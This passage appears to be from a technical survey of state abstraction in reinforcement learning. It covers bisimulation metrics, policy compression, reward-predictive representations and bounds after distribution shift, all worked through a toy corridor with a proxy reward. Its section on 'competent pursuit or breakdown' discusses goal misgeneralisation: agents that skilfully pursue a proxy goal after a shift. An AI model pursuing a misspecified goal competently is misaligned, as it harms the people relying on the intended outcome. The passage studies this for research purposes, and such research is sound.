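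The robot could also go left in only some of the runs with the coin on the left. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) gives the best policy for an agent that can use only limited information about its state. Rewritten with a penalty of $\lambda$ per bit of that information, the formula makes the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ proportional to $P(a)\,2^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, where $P(a)$ is how often the agent takes $a$ overall.

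Treat "walk left" and "walk right" as the two actions, and let $x=2^{0.9/\lambda}$. If the robot rarely walks left, the formula multiplies that small probability by about $x$ when the coin is on the left and divides it by about $x$ when the coin is on the right. On average it changes by a factor of $px+(1-p)/x$. Walking left dies out if this factor is below 1, which happens when $x<(1-p)/p$, or

$$\lambda>\frac{0.9}{\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

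| Share of coins on the left | Bits to note the side | Return it earns | Dropping beats full noting above | Best policy ignores the coin above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | no price |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.0114 | 0.0009 | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000214 | 0.0000009 | 0.042 | 0.045 |

Both limits approach zero as $p$ does, because the return falls in proportion to $p$ while the number of bits falls more slowly. For any positive penalty per bit, the robot therefore drops a distinction that is rare enough. But the limits fall very slowly. At a penalty of 0.05, full noting stops being worthwhile when about 1 coin in 100,000 is on the left. At 0.01, it stops being worthwhile at about 2 in $10^{27}$, far rarer than anything a training run would contain. A low penalty therefore explains the loss of very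 few distinctions that the agent meets.

If the coin is never on the left, recording which side it is on takes no bits and adds no reward, so the penalty on bits favours neither recording the side nor ignoring it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the reward in such levels also gives no signal against the proxy.

Policy confounding brings a distinction towards this limit during training. Suppose the coin is equally often on either side, and let $q$ be the share of visits to cell 4 in which it is on the left. Looking at the coin there adds $0.81q$ to the expected return per visit, because when the coin is on the left, turning back is worth 0.81 and going on is worth nothing. As the policy settles, $q$ falls towards zero, and so does the largest penalty for looking that would still be worth accepting. In Suau's Key2Door figures, recording whether the agent has the key when it is next to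 the door takes 0.65 bits under a random policy and 0.03 bits when the agent takes the best action 80 per cent of the time.

The agents in the maze experiments faced no explicit penalty, so this derivation describes a pressure that may have acted on them but that nobody measured. Lai and Gershman found behaviour consistent with such a pressure in people. They asked 200 online participants to learn which of three keys to press for each image. The participants favoured keys they pressed often overall, even for images where another key was better, and did so more under time pressure.

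Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, build the penalty into a learning algorithm. At each step, they subtract from the reward an amount that grows with how much more likely the chosen action is in this state than overall. In the corridor, a robot that walks to the coin would be penalized for $H(p)$ bits on average for each of its two moves, or $1.9H(p)$ in total after discounting. At $p=0.01$, giving up the coin would then score higher if the penalty were above about 0.059 per bit, roughly half the earlier threshold.

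In tests of the algorithm on two grid worlds with dangerous cells, averaged over 50 seeds, higher penalties for distinguishing states produced simpler policies and lower returns. The agents still adapted their actions to the state near holes and along the cliff edge, where a mistake loses a lot of reward. A distinction can be worth the penalty in such places because its benefit depends on how much reward is at stake as well as how often the distinction arises.

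Wu and Sims also trained agents on a sequence of 20 layouts, switching every 100 episodes. Agents with a higher penalty on detail lost less return after each change but ended with a lower return in each layout. Some of the details they failed to learn were the positions of hazards, which were of no use in the next layout. Dropping a distinction can therefore help after a shift if the distinction was specific to the old environment. These agents may also have lost less partly because they had less return to lose.

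### Rate-distortion abstractions

Rate-distortion theory gives the minimum number of bits needed to describe something when a small average error is allowed. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses it to build abstractions by minimising the number of bits that the abstract states and actions retain, plus a weight times the average distortion. The distortion is a bisimulation distance between each state-action pair and the pair that represents it in the abstraction. The average is over a reference distribution, which can be the distribution of state-action pairs the agent visits.

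In the corridor, this objective gives the same result as the penalty per bit. On Rosas's scale, two states that differ only in the coin's place are at most 1 apart. Suppose the robot's path does not depend on the coin, and let the state with the coin on the right represent each class. Dropping the coin's place then adds at most $p$ to the average distortion and saves $H(p)$ bits. Dropping it is better under this objective whenever the weight on distortion is below $H(p)/p$, which is 8.1 at $p=0.01$, 11.4 at $p=0.001$ and 21 at one in a million. Since $H(p)/p$ grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, any fixed weight leads to dropping the coin's place once the coin is on the left rarely enough.

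Rosas proves that the largest distortion in any state is at most the average distortion divided by the smallest weight of any state. If the rarest state has a weight of 0.001, this bound is 1,000 times the average. If some state has no weight, the average doesn't limit the worst case.

Rosas's experiments support lossy compression in general. In three small control tasks (Four Rooms, Taxi and DoorKey), his method reached optimal performance while keeping, by an information measure, about 32, 16 and 13 per cent of the state-action pairs respectively. Exact bisimulation merged no states in any of them. But Rosas weighted all state-action pairs equally, no matter how rarely an agent would reach them. With equal weights, the corridor's coin would count as being on the left half the time, so the experiments do not test whether the method drops rare distinctions.

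Rosas also proposes a rule for when to refine an abstraction during learning. The agent starts with a coarse abstraction and moves to a finer one when its remaining learning error falls below the average distortion. If the average is weighted by the agent's own visits and the coin always lies in cell 5, leaving out the coin's position gives an average distortion of zero. The learning error can't fall below zero, so under this rule the agent would never start tracking the coin's position.

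## What representations learned for one reward lose

Rosas's method builds its abstraction from a full list of states, transitions and rewards. An agent that sees camera images has no such list, so it must learn from samples which situations to represent alike. Deep bisimulation for control, which Amy Zhang and co-authors introduced in 2020, trains a neural network to represent situations so that the distances between them match the bisimulation metric. The metric depends on the reward, so the information the network keeps does too.

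### Training distances to match the reward

The method uses an encoder, a network that turns a state $s$ into a list of numbers $z=\phi(s)$, and a second network that predicts the next $z$ as a probability distribution $\hat P$. Training repeatedly picks two steps, $i$ and $j$, from the agent's stored experience and adjusts the encoder to reduce an error called the loss. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, give it as

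$$J(\phi)=\big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-\tau_{ij}\big)^2\quad\text{with}\quad \tau_{ij}=\gamma\,W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j)+|r_i-r_j|$$

Here $\hat P_i$ is the predicted distribution of the next representation after step $i$, and $\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1$ is the current distance between the two representations, the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. The target $\tau_{ij}$ is the discounted distance between the two predicted next representations plus the gap between the two rewards the agent received. $W_2$ is similar to the Kantorovich distance, but it squares the distance each unit of probability moves and takes the square root of the total. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, explain that the method predicts bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to avoid a heavy computation. For a single coordinate with means $m_1,m_2$ and standard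 deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, the distance is then $\sqrt{(m_1-m_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$.

Training pulls the two representations together if they lie further apart than the target and pushes them apart if they lie closer.

Suppose the two steps are moves to the right from (4,5) and from (4,1). Under the proxy reward, both moves earn 1 and end the run, so the target is 0 and training pulls the two representations together. Under the intended reward, one move earns 1 and the other earns 0, so the target is 1. Moves to the right from (3,5) and (3,1) earn the same as each other under either reward, so their target is 0.9 times the distance between the next two representations. The target is therefore 0 under the proxy reward and 0.9 under the intended one.

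The loss only covers states that the agent has visited. If the coin was always in cell 5, no two steps differ in the coin's position, so the loss does not constrain the distance between the representations of (4,5) and (4,1). The representation of (4,1) then depends on how the network generalizes to an input it was not trained on.

The loss also compares only the actions that the agent took. Suppose the coin lies on either side equally often, the reward is the intended one, and the robot has learned to always walk to the coin. It moves right from (3,5) and left from (3,1), and in both cases it earns nothing on that move and 1 on the next. Because the rewards match at every step, the target distance between (3,5) and (3,1) is 0, although the two states call for opposite moves. Merging mirror-image states is harmless if the agent also relabels its actions, but deep bisimulation does not relabel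 them. In the methods that Luo and colleagues study, the encoder also learns from errors in the agent's value estimates, which works against this merge because a move to the right is worth 0.9 from (3,5) but only 0.729 from (3,1).

### A reward on one coordinate

Bastankhah and colleagues tested how much the representation depends on the reward. They ran the original code in a two-dimensional maze where the agent observes its position $(x,y)$ and five numbers of random noise. One reward was the negative distance to a goal at (10, 10), which depends on both coordinates. The other was the negative distance between $x$ and a target value, which does not depend on $y$. They measured how much the representation varied with each part of the observation. With the reward on $x$ alone, the representation became much less sensitive to $y$.

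In an open room, the exact metric would go further and ignore $y$ entirely. A move there changes $x$ by the same amount whatever $y$ is, so two positions with the same $x$ earn the same rewards under every sequence of actions and lie at distance 0. In a maze, $y$ can still matter because a wall may block the way to the target at one height and not at another. If the agent later had to reach (10, 10) with the encoder it had trained on $x$, it would have little information about its $y$ coordinate.

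This demonstrates the effect directly, but only in one maze and with one method. It comes from an appendix and serves to motivate a competing method that learns representations without any reward.

The same appendix also reports a contrary result. The encoder mostly ignored noise that was independent from step to step, but its representations varied much more with noise that resembled the previous step's, even though the noise never affected the reward. Bastankhah and colleagues trace this to the network that predicts the next representation. It can predict future noise from present noise, so two states that differ only in noise get different predictions, and the distance between those predictions keeps their representations apart. The predictions varied with the noise in much the same way as the representations.

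The loss pulls together the representations of two states that differ only in noise, but this pull can be weak when the noise persists. Suppose the representations lie a distance $D$ apart. If a fraction $\rho$ of the noise carries over to the next step, the predicted means lie $\rho D$ apart and the target distance is $\gamma\rho D$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With independent noise, $\rho=0$ and the target is 0. With $\rho=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the target is about $0.94D$, only 6 per cent below the current distance. Repeated updates would still shrink $D$ to zero eventually, unless other parts of training keep the representations apart.

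In these terms, the coin's position is noise with $\rho=1$, since the coin never moves during a run. In a long run with discount factor 0.99, the target for two states far from any reward would be $0.99D$. A learned encoder may therefore keep the coin's position for a long time under a proxy reward, although exact bisimulation discards it.

### Rewards that are sparse or equal on average

Deep bisimulation can also merge states that differ in ways the current task needs. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, describe how this happens when rewards are rare. Let $R$ be the largest difference in expected reward between any two states under the agent's policy, and let $D$ be the largest distance between any two states. Moving a unit of earth never costs more than $D$, so the definition of the metric gives $D\le c_R R+c_T D$, and therefore

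$$D\le\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,R$$

Liang and colleagues credit this bound to Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong. If the agent never earns a reward, $R$ is zero and every state lies at distance 0 from every other. A robot that always goes left never earns a reward if the coin always lies in cell 5. The metric for its policy then merges all three live states with the coin in cell 5, so it does not even distinguish which cell the robot is in. Rare rewards cause a milder form of this problem. If 1 step in 1,000 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, only about 2 in 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of steps differ in reward.

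Their remedy replaces the actual rewards with random draws from a learned prediction, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ cannot fall below a set minimum. Two independent draws with the same mean differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about $1.13\sigma$, so the distances no longer collapse to zero. But this gap is the same for every pair of states with equal predictions, so it doesn't reflect how the states differ. The predictor also learns from sums of rewards over several steps, which separates states near a reward from states far away. But when a robot always goes right under the proxy reward, these sums are the same wherever the coin lies.

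Liang and colleagues also give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, measuring unfamiliarity with the same learned distance. They report that their agent outperformed recent alternatives on simulated robot-arm tasks and in mazes. The bonus is meant to ignore irrelevant novelty, but if the encoder has merged the two coin positions, the agent also gets no bonus for finding a coin in an unusual place.

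Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found another reason why distinct states can look alike. In their example, the agent picks one of two actions with equal probability in each of two states. One action earns 0 and the other earns 1, but the action that earns 1 differs between the states. The usual metric for a fixed policy subtracts one state's average reward from the other's. Both averages are 0.5, and in this example the metric puts the states at distance 0. An agent that merged them could not learn which action earns 1 in each state.

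They propose averaging the reward gap over all pairs of actions that the policy might take in the two states. The rewards differ in half of these pairs, so the gap becomes 0.5. However, comparing the first state with itself also gives 0.5, because the two actions are drawn independently, so the average separates the states less well than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues apply their formula to two earlier methods, MICo and SimSR. Of the two, only MICo uses a distance that can be positive between a state and itself.

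The new gap also doesn't help with the robot that always walks to the coin, because that robot's policy has no randomness to average over. States (3,5) and (3,1) remain at distance 0. Zhang and colleagues do report better returns in simulated control tasks after combining the new gap with a weight that adapts the balance between rewards and next states.

### How much the distance loss contributes

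Luo and colleagues tested five methods that learn such distances, including deep bisimulation, MICo and SimSR. They used 20 tasks with numerical observations and 14 with images, and added various distractions, for 370 combinations of task and distraction. They measured returns and how well each encoder filtered out the distractions.

Two agents without any distance loss, SAC and DeepMDP, were strong competitors. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard algorithm that learns its representation only from value and policy training. DeepMDP also trains its encoder to predict the reward and the next representation. SimSR did best on the tasks with numerical observations, but mostly because it predicts its own next representation and scales every representation to the same length. When Luo and colleagues trained the encoder on the distance loss alone, the loss brought only a marginal benefit in filtering.

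These results make it harder to tell which part of training caused the maze encoder to neglect $y$. The distance loss may be the cause, but the deep bisimulation code also trains the encoder to predict rewards, and predicting a reward that depends only on $x$ doesn't require $y$.

The study also illustrates how the choice of reward affects what counts as a distraction. Luo and colleagues divide each task's hidden state into a relevant part and noise, which changes independently of everything else and doesn't affect the reward. An encoder achieves perfect denoising if it gives two observations the same representation exactly when their relevant parts are equal. Under the proxy reward, the coin's position meets both conditions for noise, so an encoder would have to drop it to achieve perfect denoising. Under the intended reward, that encoder would be missing a relevant variable.

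### Maximising reward and predicting it

So far every representation has served the reward that trained it. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, ask which abstractions an agent can reuse when the reward changes. They compare two kinds. A reward-maximising abstraction lets an agent that sees only the classes find a policy that earns the most reward. A reward-predictive abstraction lets it predict the expected rewards after any sequence of actions:

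$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_1,\dots,R_t)\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_t\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R_1,\dots,R_t)\mid \phi(s),a_1,\dots,a_t\big]$$

Their first example is a grid of three columns and three rows, in which the agent earns 1 when it enters the right-hand column. Always moving right is optimal, so a reward-maximising abstraction can put all nine cells into one class. If the cells are weighted equally, moving right earns an average of 1/3 and every other move earns 0, which is enough to find the best policy. But with only one class, the agent cannot tell when the reward will come. A reward-predictive abstraction needs three classes, one for each column, and ignores the row. If a second task rewards a different column, the agent must know its column to decide between left and right, so it can reuse the three classes but not the single class.

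The single class merges states by best action, the coarsest of the five conditions of Li and colleagues. In a deterministic environment, the reward-predictive classes are the same as the bisimulation classes. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two can differ when outcomes are random. One state in their example leads to a reward of 0.5 at every later step. Another leads, with equal probability, to a reward of 1 at every later step or to no reward at all. The expected rewards are the same, so a representation made of arbitrary numbers can merge the two starting states and still predict the averages, while bisimulation keeps them separate.

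Lehnert and colleagues compared the two kinds of abstraction without relying on any particular learning algorithm. They scored all 21,147 ways to group nine states on one task, both by the reward that the resulting policy earned and by the error in predicted rewards. They then tested the best 5 per cent under each score on other tasks. They did this for column worlds, for 100 random tasks that shared one hidden grouping into three classes, and for small grids with different walls and goals. In every set, the groupings with low prediction error earned more on the new tasks than those that had earned most on the first. On the small grids, which no grouping could simplify without loss, this advantage shrank when the researchers allowed only three classes.

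In another simulation, an agent faced 20 tasks in a row. Each had nine states and one of two hidden groupings, one occurring in 75 per cent of tasks and the other in 25 per cent. The agent knew each task's transitions and rewards in full, and could store groupings and reuse them. When it judged groupings by prediction error, it stored exactly the two hidden ones and used them in the right proportion. When it judged them by reward, it needed at least four or five groupings to do equally well, because a grouping that suited one task often failed on the next.

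In the next experiment, the agents had to learn their own groupings of states. Two mazes were mirror images, so the best move differed in every cell. Each observation also included an irrelevant detail, either a light or dark background or a colour that appeared only in the right half of the maze. After two tasks, the agent that learned reward-predictive groupings had one that ignored the background and another that ignored the colour. It reused them in the remaining three tasks, even in a different maze, and learned faster. The agent that learned reward-maximising groupings reused one only in the third task, which was identical to the first.

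Lehnert and Littman compressed a grid of 100 cells into 50 classes. When they grouped cells by similar optimal values in one task, two corners of the grid shared a class because they were about equally far from the goal. A second task required different moves in these corners, and an agent using that grouping did not finish it within 5,000 steps. When they grouped neighbouring cells instead, which roughly preserves the rewards that follow any sequence of moves, the agent finished quickly.

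### The combination lock

These simulations support the claim that reward-predictive abstractions transfer, but the new tasks usually kept the same irrelevant features. Lehnert and Littman also tested a case where the irrelevant feature changed. In their task, a lock has three dials with five digits each, which gives 125 states. The agent can turn any dial, but the right one is broken and spins at random. The agent earns a reward when the left and middle dials both show 4. The right dial is therefore irrelevant, and a reward-predictive abstraction needs only 25 classes.

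| | Irrelevant dial | Result with the reward-predictive classes from training |
|---|---|---|
| First test lock: new combination, left dial turns the other way | right | learns almost as fast as with a hand-made abstraction |
| Second test lock: new combination, middle dial broken instead | middle | learns more slowly than with no abstraction |

The classes transfer to the first test lock because the right dial is still irrelevant there, although the transitions, rewards and best policy have all changed. The second test lock opens only when the right dial is on one particular digit, and the classes omit that dial. An abstraction that grouped states by their optimal values in the training lock slowed learning in both tests.

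*Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) complicates this result. In its experiment, the dials appeared as images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. The algorithm is a version of partition refinement that works on recorded experience. It first splits states by reward, then splits classes by how often the agent would later visit each existing class. It correctly grouped the 1,000 possible combinations into 100 classes, ignoring the broken right dial. An agent that kept the learned encoder fixed and trained only a final layer on new locks learned faster than one that started from scratch or from the network of an agent that had solved the training lock.

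The advantage was largest on a lock where the left dial was broken and the right dial mattered, although the encoder could not see the right dial. Lehnert and colleagues explain that the agent could still see the middle dial and turn it to the correct digit. It then only had to keep turning the right dial until the lock opened, which did not require seeing its digit. They add that this strategy might not work in other tasks.

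The second test lock in the earlier study also allowed such a solution. Each run started with the left dial correct and the right dial four turns from its correct digit, so an agent could open the lock by turning the right dial four times. The classes permitted this policy, but the learning algorithm did worse with them than without any abstraction.

When a wrong attempt does little harm, an agent can make up for a missing distinction by trying again. But in the corridor, the run ends when the robot enters either end cell, so a robot that doesn't see the coin gets only one attempt and fails whenever the coin is at the other end.

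### Reusing classes built on the proxy reward

The classes a corridor robot learns under the proxy reward work for some new rewards but not others. A reward-maximising abstraction can put all six live states into one class, since moving right is always best. A reward-predictive abstraction needs three classes, one for each cell. The table gives the best expected return from cell 3 for three new rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9 and the coin equally likely to be on either side. Policies may choose actions at random.

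| New reward of 1 for | No merging | One class | One class per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| entering cell 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| every arrival in cell 3 | 4.74 | 0.76 | 4.74 |
| reaching the coin | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The second reward requires the robot to step out of cell 3 and straight back, which it can do only if it knows which cell it is in. The single class fails at this, while the three classes lose nothing. For the coin, the reward-predictive classes are no better than the single class, because the coin's location doesn't help predict proxy rewards and the abstraction omits it. Lehnert and colleagues state the same limit for their own example, where classes for columns don't help with a task that depends on rows.

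Training on the intended reward does not solve the problem if the coin is always in cell 5 in the training data, because the robot's cell alone then predicts every reward. Lehnert and Littman avoided this in their experiments by collecting data on every state and action. They note that the representation may predict only some reward sequences accurately when the data is less complete, and they leave that case to future work.

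## What the merge does after the states shift

An agent with a fixed merge treats a new state like the other states of its class. A shift leaves the rewards and transitions of every original state as they were, but it changes which states lie behind each class. The agent can then go wrong by three routes:

1. Unseen states appear in a class and inherit the action that suited the seen ones. In training the coin always lay in cell 5, and now it lies in cell 1. The robot goes right from (3,1) because going right was best in (3,5).
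2. The proportions inside a class change, so the learned average reward is wrong. The coin lay on the left in 10 per cent of training runs and now lies there in 90 per cent. The robot still goes right and earns 0.09 on average, when always going left would earn 0.81.
3. The transitions of a class change, so the agent's predictions fail. Put a locked door between cells 4 and 5 and a key in cell 3, where every training run starts. The robot always holds the key, so its classes omit it, and when a run starts in cell 4 without the key, the move that should take it to cell 5 leaves it in cell 4.

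A state that never appeared in training is the extreme case of a changed proportion, since its share rises from zero, and the designers get no warning from the training return.

### Competent pursuit or breakdown

The coin's place and the key both stay constant in training, so ignoring either one costs the robot nothing there. Their omission has very different effects after a shift:

| What the classes omit | Change in use | What the robot does | Intended return | Proxy return | Best possible proxy return |
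|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the coin's place | the coin lies in cell 1 | walks to cell 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| the key | the run starts in cell 4 without the key | pushes against the locked door | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The robot that ignores the coin still gets the highest possible proxy reward. The robot that ignores the key fails under both rewards, even though it could have fetched the key and entered cell 5 on its third move.

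The class average $\bar r(c,a)$ automatically meets bisimulation's condition on rewards, because it is a single number per class and action. If merged states also have the same class transitions, in every state including unvisited ones, the merge is a bisimulation for $\bar r$. An agent that has tried every action in every class then knows the optimal values for $\bar r$ in all states, so it pursues $\bar r$ competently in whatever states it meets after the shift. If the coin was always in cell 5 in training, $\bar r$ is the proxy reward.

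In this model, the transitions of the merged states therefore determine whether the agent stays competent, and their rewards determine what it is competent at. Langosco and colleagues similarly say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding its reward function.

If the transitions match only among visited states, the agent isn't guaranteed to act competently, but it still can. A robot that merges cells 2, 3 and 4 can't predict when it will reach an end, but it will reach cell 5 from any start if it always goes right.

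The result also suggests that, to produce competent pursuit of a proxy, training runs must vary everything the proxy depends on, such as whether the robot holds the key, and keep constant whatever separates the proxy from the intended reward. Langosco and colleagues' requirement that training be diverse covers the first of these conditions. They note that without that diversity, learning algorithms tend to memorise simple action sequences that stop working after a shift.

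They tried out their test, which compares goal-directed with arbitrary behaviour, in a small grid where the state consists of the agent's position and the goal's. The table gives negative logarithms of each path's probability, so a lower number means a more probable path:

| Path | If the agent has a goal | If the policy is arbitrary | Probability that the agent has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| start and goal as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
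| goal moved, agent goes to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| start moved, agent gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| agent finds the goal from any start | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The agent that goes to the goal's old place behaves as if it merged states that differ only in where the goal is. The stuck agent memorised one path and moved at random everywhere else. The test clearly separates the two agents here, but Langosco and colleagues caution that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The test could also misclassify the robot at the locked door, because that robot stays in cell 4 for good, as would a robot whose goal was to be there.

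Langosco and colleagues consider an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal more dangerous than an incapable one, because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable agent can only cause accidents. A repair that makes the agent more capable can therefore make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of transitions and a model of rewards. If the reward model is biased, a better transition model lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

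For example, suppose the intended reward in the corridor also subtracts 1 for entering cell 5 when it is empty. The coin lies in cell 1, and the robot starts in cell 4 without the key. A robot that ignores both the key and the coin pushes against the door and scores 0. If the designers change its classes to distinguish states by the key but not the coin, it fetches the key, enters the empty cell on its third move and scores −0.81.

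Agents that learn their own model of the environment may not model transitions accurately enough to act competently off their usual paths. MuZero plans with a learned model that is trained to predict values, with no direct requirement on what its internal states retain. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), the model predicts values poorly for policies unlike those MuZero has followed. Even for MuZero's own policy, the errors grow quickly as the model predicts further ahead.

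### Measuring a merge by the visits of one policy

Guarantees for learned abstractions often hold only on the training distribution. *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (2020) bounds the loss of a policy that imitates a demonstrator using merged states. If the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most $k$ in total, averaged over a distribution of states, the average loss is at most $k R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The paper extends this bound from the training states to other states drawn from the same distribution. In every training state of the corridor, a policy that always goes right matches a demonstrator who walks to the coin, so $k=0$. Once the coin is on the left, the two policies differ in every live state and the bound puts no useful limit on the loss.

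Mustakim and Lehnert bound the loss when training and test runs start from different states, even if the two have no starting states in common. Their agents see only part of the situation, so the state is the whole history of observations and actions, and an abstraction sorts these histories into a finite number of classes.

Their bound builds on what they call a successor-weighted model reduction. It is an approximate bisimulation that averages the mismatch over one policy's visits instead of taking the worst case. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of discounted visits in which policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $r_\phi$ and $P_\phi$ be the rewards and transitions of the classes. The reduction must satisfy

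$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\big|r(s,a)-r_\phi(\phi(s),a)\big|\le\varepsilon_r$$

$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\sum_{C}\Big|\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s,a)-P_\phi(C\mid \phi(s),a)\Big|\le\varepsilon_p$$

The name comes from the successor representation, an older term for expected discounted visits. Because rare states have little weight, the two conditions allow much coarser merges than a worst-case condition.

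Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate this with an infinite chain, in which an agent starts some steps to the right of a reward and walks left towards it. Two classes are enough, one for the rewarded end and one for every other position. Suppose the agent starts 10 steps away, the discount factor is 0.9 and the large class uses averaged transitions. The model then gives each step a 6 per cent chance of reaching the end. At the position next to the end, the true chance is 100 per cent, so the mismatch there is 1.88 out of a possible 2. Averaged over visits, the mismatch is only 0.15. If the agent starts 50 steps away, the average falls to 0.002, partly because a reward that distant is worth only 0.006.

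The merge can fail because of the policy used to set the weights. If the weights come from an agent that always walks right, away from the reward, that agent sees only zero rewards. Merging the whole chain into one class then gives zero error, even though it removes the distinctions between states that the task depends on.

Mustakim and Lehnert avoid this in their bound by measuring errors under two policies, the best one for the original task and the one the agent learns from the classes. With a single class and a start 10 steps away, an agent that keeps walking right loses $0.9^9=0.387$. The error over the states the best policy visits includes the missed reward, and the bound is exactly 0.387.

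This safeguard doesn't help if the corridor's coin always lies in cell 5, since no policy can move the coin. The error then shows up only in runs that start with the coin elsewhere.

### The bound after a shift

For that case Mustakim and Lehnert compare the merged process the agent learned in training with the merged process that the test runs produce. Their bound on the loss in the test runs is

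$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big(E_r(d)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}E_p(d)+G_r(d)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}G_p(d)\Big)$$

where $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible total. The outer sum has two parts, one with the test visits of the best policy for the test runs and one with those of the learned policy. The terms have these meanings:

- $E_r$ is the average gap between a state's reward and its class's reward in the test runs. It is large when a class mixes states that pay differently.
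- $E_p$ is the same gap for transitions. Each unit of probability that lands in the wrong class can cost up to $V_{\max}$ one step later, and the factor of one half is there because the sum over classes counts each misplaced unit twice.
- $G_r$ is the gap between a class's reward in training and its reward in the test runs.
- $G_p$ is that gap for transitions.

Mustakim and Lehnert call the two $E$ terms approximation error and the two $G$ terms estimation error. Unlike the earlier worst-case bound for approximate bisimulation, their bound doesn't grow with the number of states, and it has one fewer factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

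In the corridor, suppose the robot trains with the coin always in cell 5, tries every move and keeps only its own cell. Its transitions don't depend on the coin, so only the reward terms remain. If a share $p$ of the test runs have the coin on the left, and the test averages weight the two coin positions by $1-p$ and $p$, the approximation error contributes $3.6\,p(1-p)$ and the estimation error $1.8\,p$:

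| Share of coins on the left in use | From approximation error | From estimation error | Bound | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.324 | 0.18 | 0.504 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The worst-case bound for this merge was 200, so weighting by test visits gives a much tighter bound. Separating the two errors also shows whether retraining with the same classes would help. In the last row, each class contains only one state that occurs in the test runs, so the classes describe those runs perfectly. The robot fails only because it learned its rewards from other states, and if it trained again with the same classes, it would go left and lose nothing. In the row for 0.5, no policy on these classes can earn more than 0.45, so more training wouldn't help without a finer merge.

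Errors in transitions increase the bound much more. For the robot at the locked door, the learned model predicts a reward of 1 and the end of the run, but neither happens. The learned policy's visits alone push the bound to at least 100, ten times $V_{\max}$, while the actual loss is 0.81, so the bound is correct but useless.

### How the number of classes matters

Mustakim and Lehnert distinguish four reasons an agent does badly in the test runs. Its classes may be too coarse to express the best policy (type 1), or it may have had too little data to learn about all of them (type 2). In the test runs, it may visit classes that it rarely or never visited in training (type 3), or the classes' average rewards and transitions may differ between training and test (type 4).

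Adding classes reduces type 1 errors but makes type 3 errors more likely. If the training and test visits to the $n$ classes follow two unrelated distributions, each drawn at random, and the agent draws $T$ samples in training, the expected share of test visits that fall in unseen classes is $(n-1)/(T+n-1)$. With 1,000 samples, that is 0.9 per cent for 10 classes and 50 per cent for 1,000 classes. Because approximation error falls as classes are added, total error follows a U-shaped curve and is lowest at an intermediate number of classes.

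In the formula behind the curve, the approximation error shrinks as $1/n^{|A|}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, but the proof relies on a lemma that gives only $n^{-1/|A|}$ for rewards and $n^{-1/(n|A|)}$ for transitions. With four actions and 1,000 classes, these three rates come to $10^{-12}$, 0.18 and 0.998, respectively. The bound for transitions hardly falls, so the theory doesn't establish the left side of the U. The formula also treats the type 4 error as a constant, although the choice of classes affects it.

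The corridor shows why the second point matters. Suppose again that the coin lies in cell 5 throughout training and in cell 1 afterwards:

| Classes | Number | Classes in use that training never visited | Class rewards that change | Return in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every live state separate | 6 | 3 | 0 | depends on arbitrary guesses |
| the robot's cell | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| distance to the coin, actions relabelled | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

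Merging by the robot's cell removes the type 3 error but creates a type 4 error, while merging by distance to the coin removes the type 3 error without creating a type 4 error. Both merges have three classes, so we could not use a limit on the number of classes to choose between them.

### The warm–cold lattice

Small abstractions succeed in Mustakim and Lehnert's main experiment, which uses the grid where the agent observes only whether each move took it closer to the goal or farther away. They formed classes by keeping the last $k$ actions and observations. With four moves and two observations, there are at most $8^k$ such sequences, or 64 for $k = 2$ and 4,096 for $k = 4$.

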